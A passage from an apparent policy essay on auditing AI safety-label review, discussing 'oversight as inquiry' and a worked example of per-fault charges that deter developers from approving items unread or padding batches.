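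It could also save expert time by first checking easily collected signals, such as click times, and then auditing suspicious batches more heavily. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* studies contracts with AI providers that combine cheap measures and expensive inspection in this way, and finds that they do better than contracts that don't adapt. Some audits should remain random, or developers will learn to keep the easily collected signals looking normal.

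### Oversight as inquiry

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco accept that measures become less reliable under pressure and want regulators to plan for it. They call this a shift from "oversight as control to oversight as inquiry". Regulators would keep measuring but also regularly investigate whether each measure still tracks what it was meant to.

A standing body would watch for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum, shrinking differences between the best systems, and test results that improve while real-world outcomes don't. Several evaluators with different incentives would check one another's work. Every major evaluation framework would expire unless someone showed that it still worked. When a measure failed, the body would ask which assumption had made it look adequate, rather than just replacing it with a harder test.

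The paper compares this to the Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990 with a mirror slightly the wrong shape. The mirror had passed its tests because the testing instruments were out of adjustment and nobody had made an effective independent check.

If a rule requires a minimum number of labels, one warning sign would be that every developer reports just over that number. Another would be that accuracy on gold items rises while the error rate in blind audits stays the same, which would suggest that annotators had learned to recognize the gold items.

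Under the proposal, regulators would also specify procedures more than target numbers. At a platform that promotes whatever keeps people scrolling, for example, engineers, outside researchers and affected users would meet periodically to ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. These meetings could uncover problems that no existing metric covers. But a company could also hold them and change nothing, and regulators could count meeting minutes as easily as signatures.

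Gasser and his coauthors acknowledge that existing institutions can't yet work this way, and they offer no evidence from a regulator that has tried it. They also don't discuss the risk that sunset clauses could let companies lobby against renewing a measure that was working. The proposal is most convincing as an addition to random audits, which would supply the independent evidence the inquiry needs.

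### One rule, rewritten

Consider the rule "every safety item approved by one reviewer". For the batch of 100,000 items, evading it saves $45,000 and costs nothing. A stricter version could combine a count, an audited error rate and a consequence:

> A reviewer who did not make the label must approve or reject every safety item. After the developer closes the batch, the regulator draws 400 approved items at random, and two independent experts judge each one without seeing the label. The developer pays $15 for each faulty item in the batch, as estimated from the sample.

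Suppose 8,000 of the 100,000 items are faulty before review, and careful reviewers catch 6,000 of them (both numbers are invented). Careful review then costs the developer an extra $45,000, or $7.50 per fault caught. A charge of $15 per fault is twice that, so careful review would still cost less than the charge if reviewers caught only 4,000 faults, at $11.25 each.

| Way of evading the rule | What the developer saves | What it costs on average |
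|---|---|---|
| Approve everything unread | $45,000 | $90,000 in extra charges, for 6,000 more faults |
| Leave a fifth of the items unread | $9,000 | $18,000 in extra charges, for 1,200 more faults |
| Approve everything unread and add 100,000 trivial items | $45,000 | $90,000 in extra charges, plus about $1,700 to click through the new items |

The charge depends on the implied number of faults rather than on a pass mark because a developer could game a pass mark in two ways. With a limit of 20 faults in 400, it could leave more than a fifth of the items unread and still pass about 95% of the time. It could also add 100,000 trivial items, which would halve the error rate from 8% to 4% but leave 8,000 faulty items in the batch. *How Humans Help LLMs* gives some theoretical support for such a charge. It finds that pay proportional to measured quality approaches the ideal result faster than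 a single bonus for passing.

A careful developer would still pay about $30,000 for the 2,000 faults its reviewers missed. The regulator could return that amount to each developer as a flat credit without changing the charge for each additional fault. If it audited only one batch in five, it would have to raise the charge per missed fault to $75 to keep the same incentive, and a developer caught submitting an unread batch would then pay $600,000.

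A developer could still easily evade the requirements by training on difficult items without entering them in the batch, so the regulator would have to compare the batch with the training records. Hiding items would then require falsifying records, which is riskier than letting reviewers click through items.

The developer could also have a language model do the reviewing and pay people to click through its decisions. If the model caught as many faults as careful people would, the audit would find nothing wrong and the developer would keep most of the $45,000. Lawmakers who only want accurate safety labels might accept that. If lawmakers want human judgment in the training, the regulator could plant wrong suggestions in the review queue and check whether anyone corrects them.
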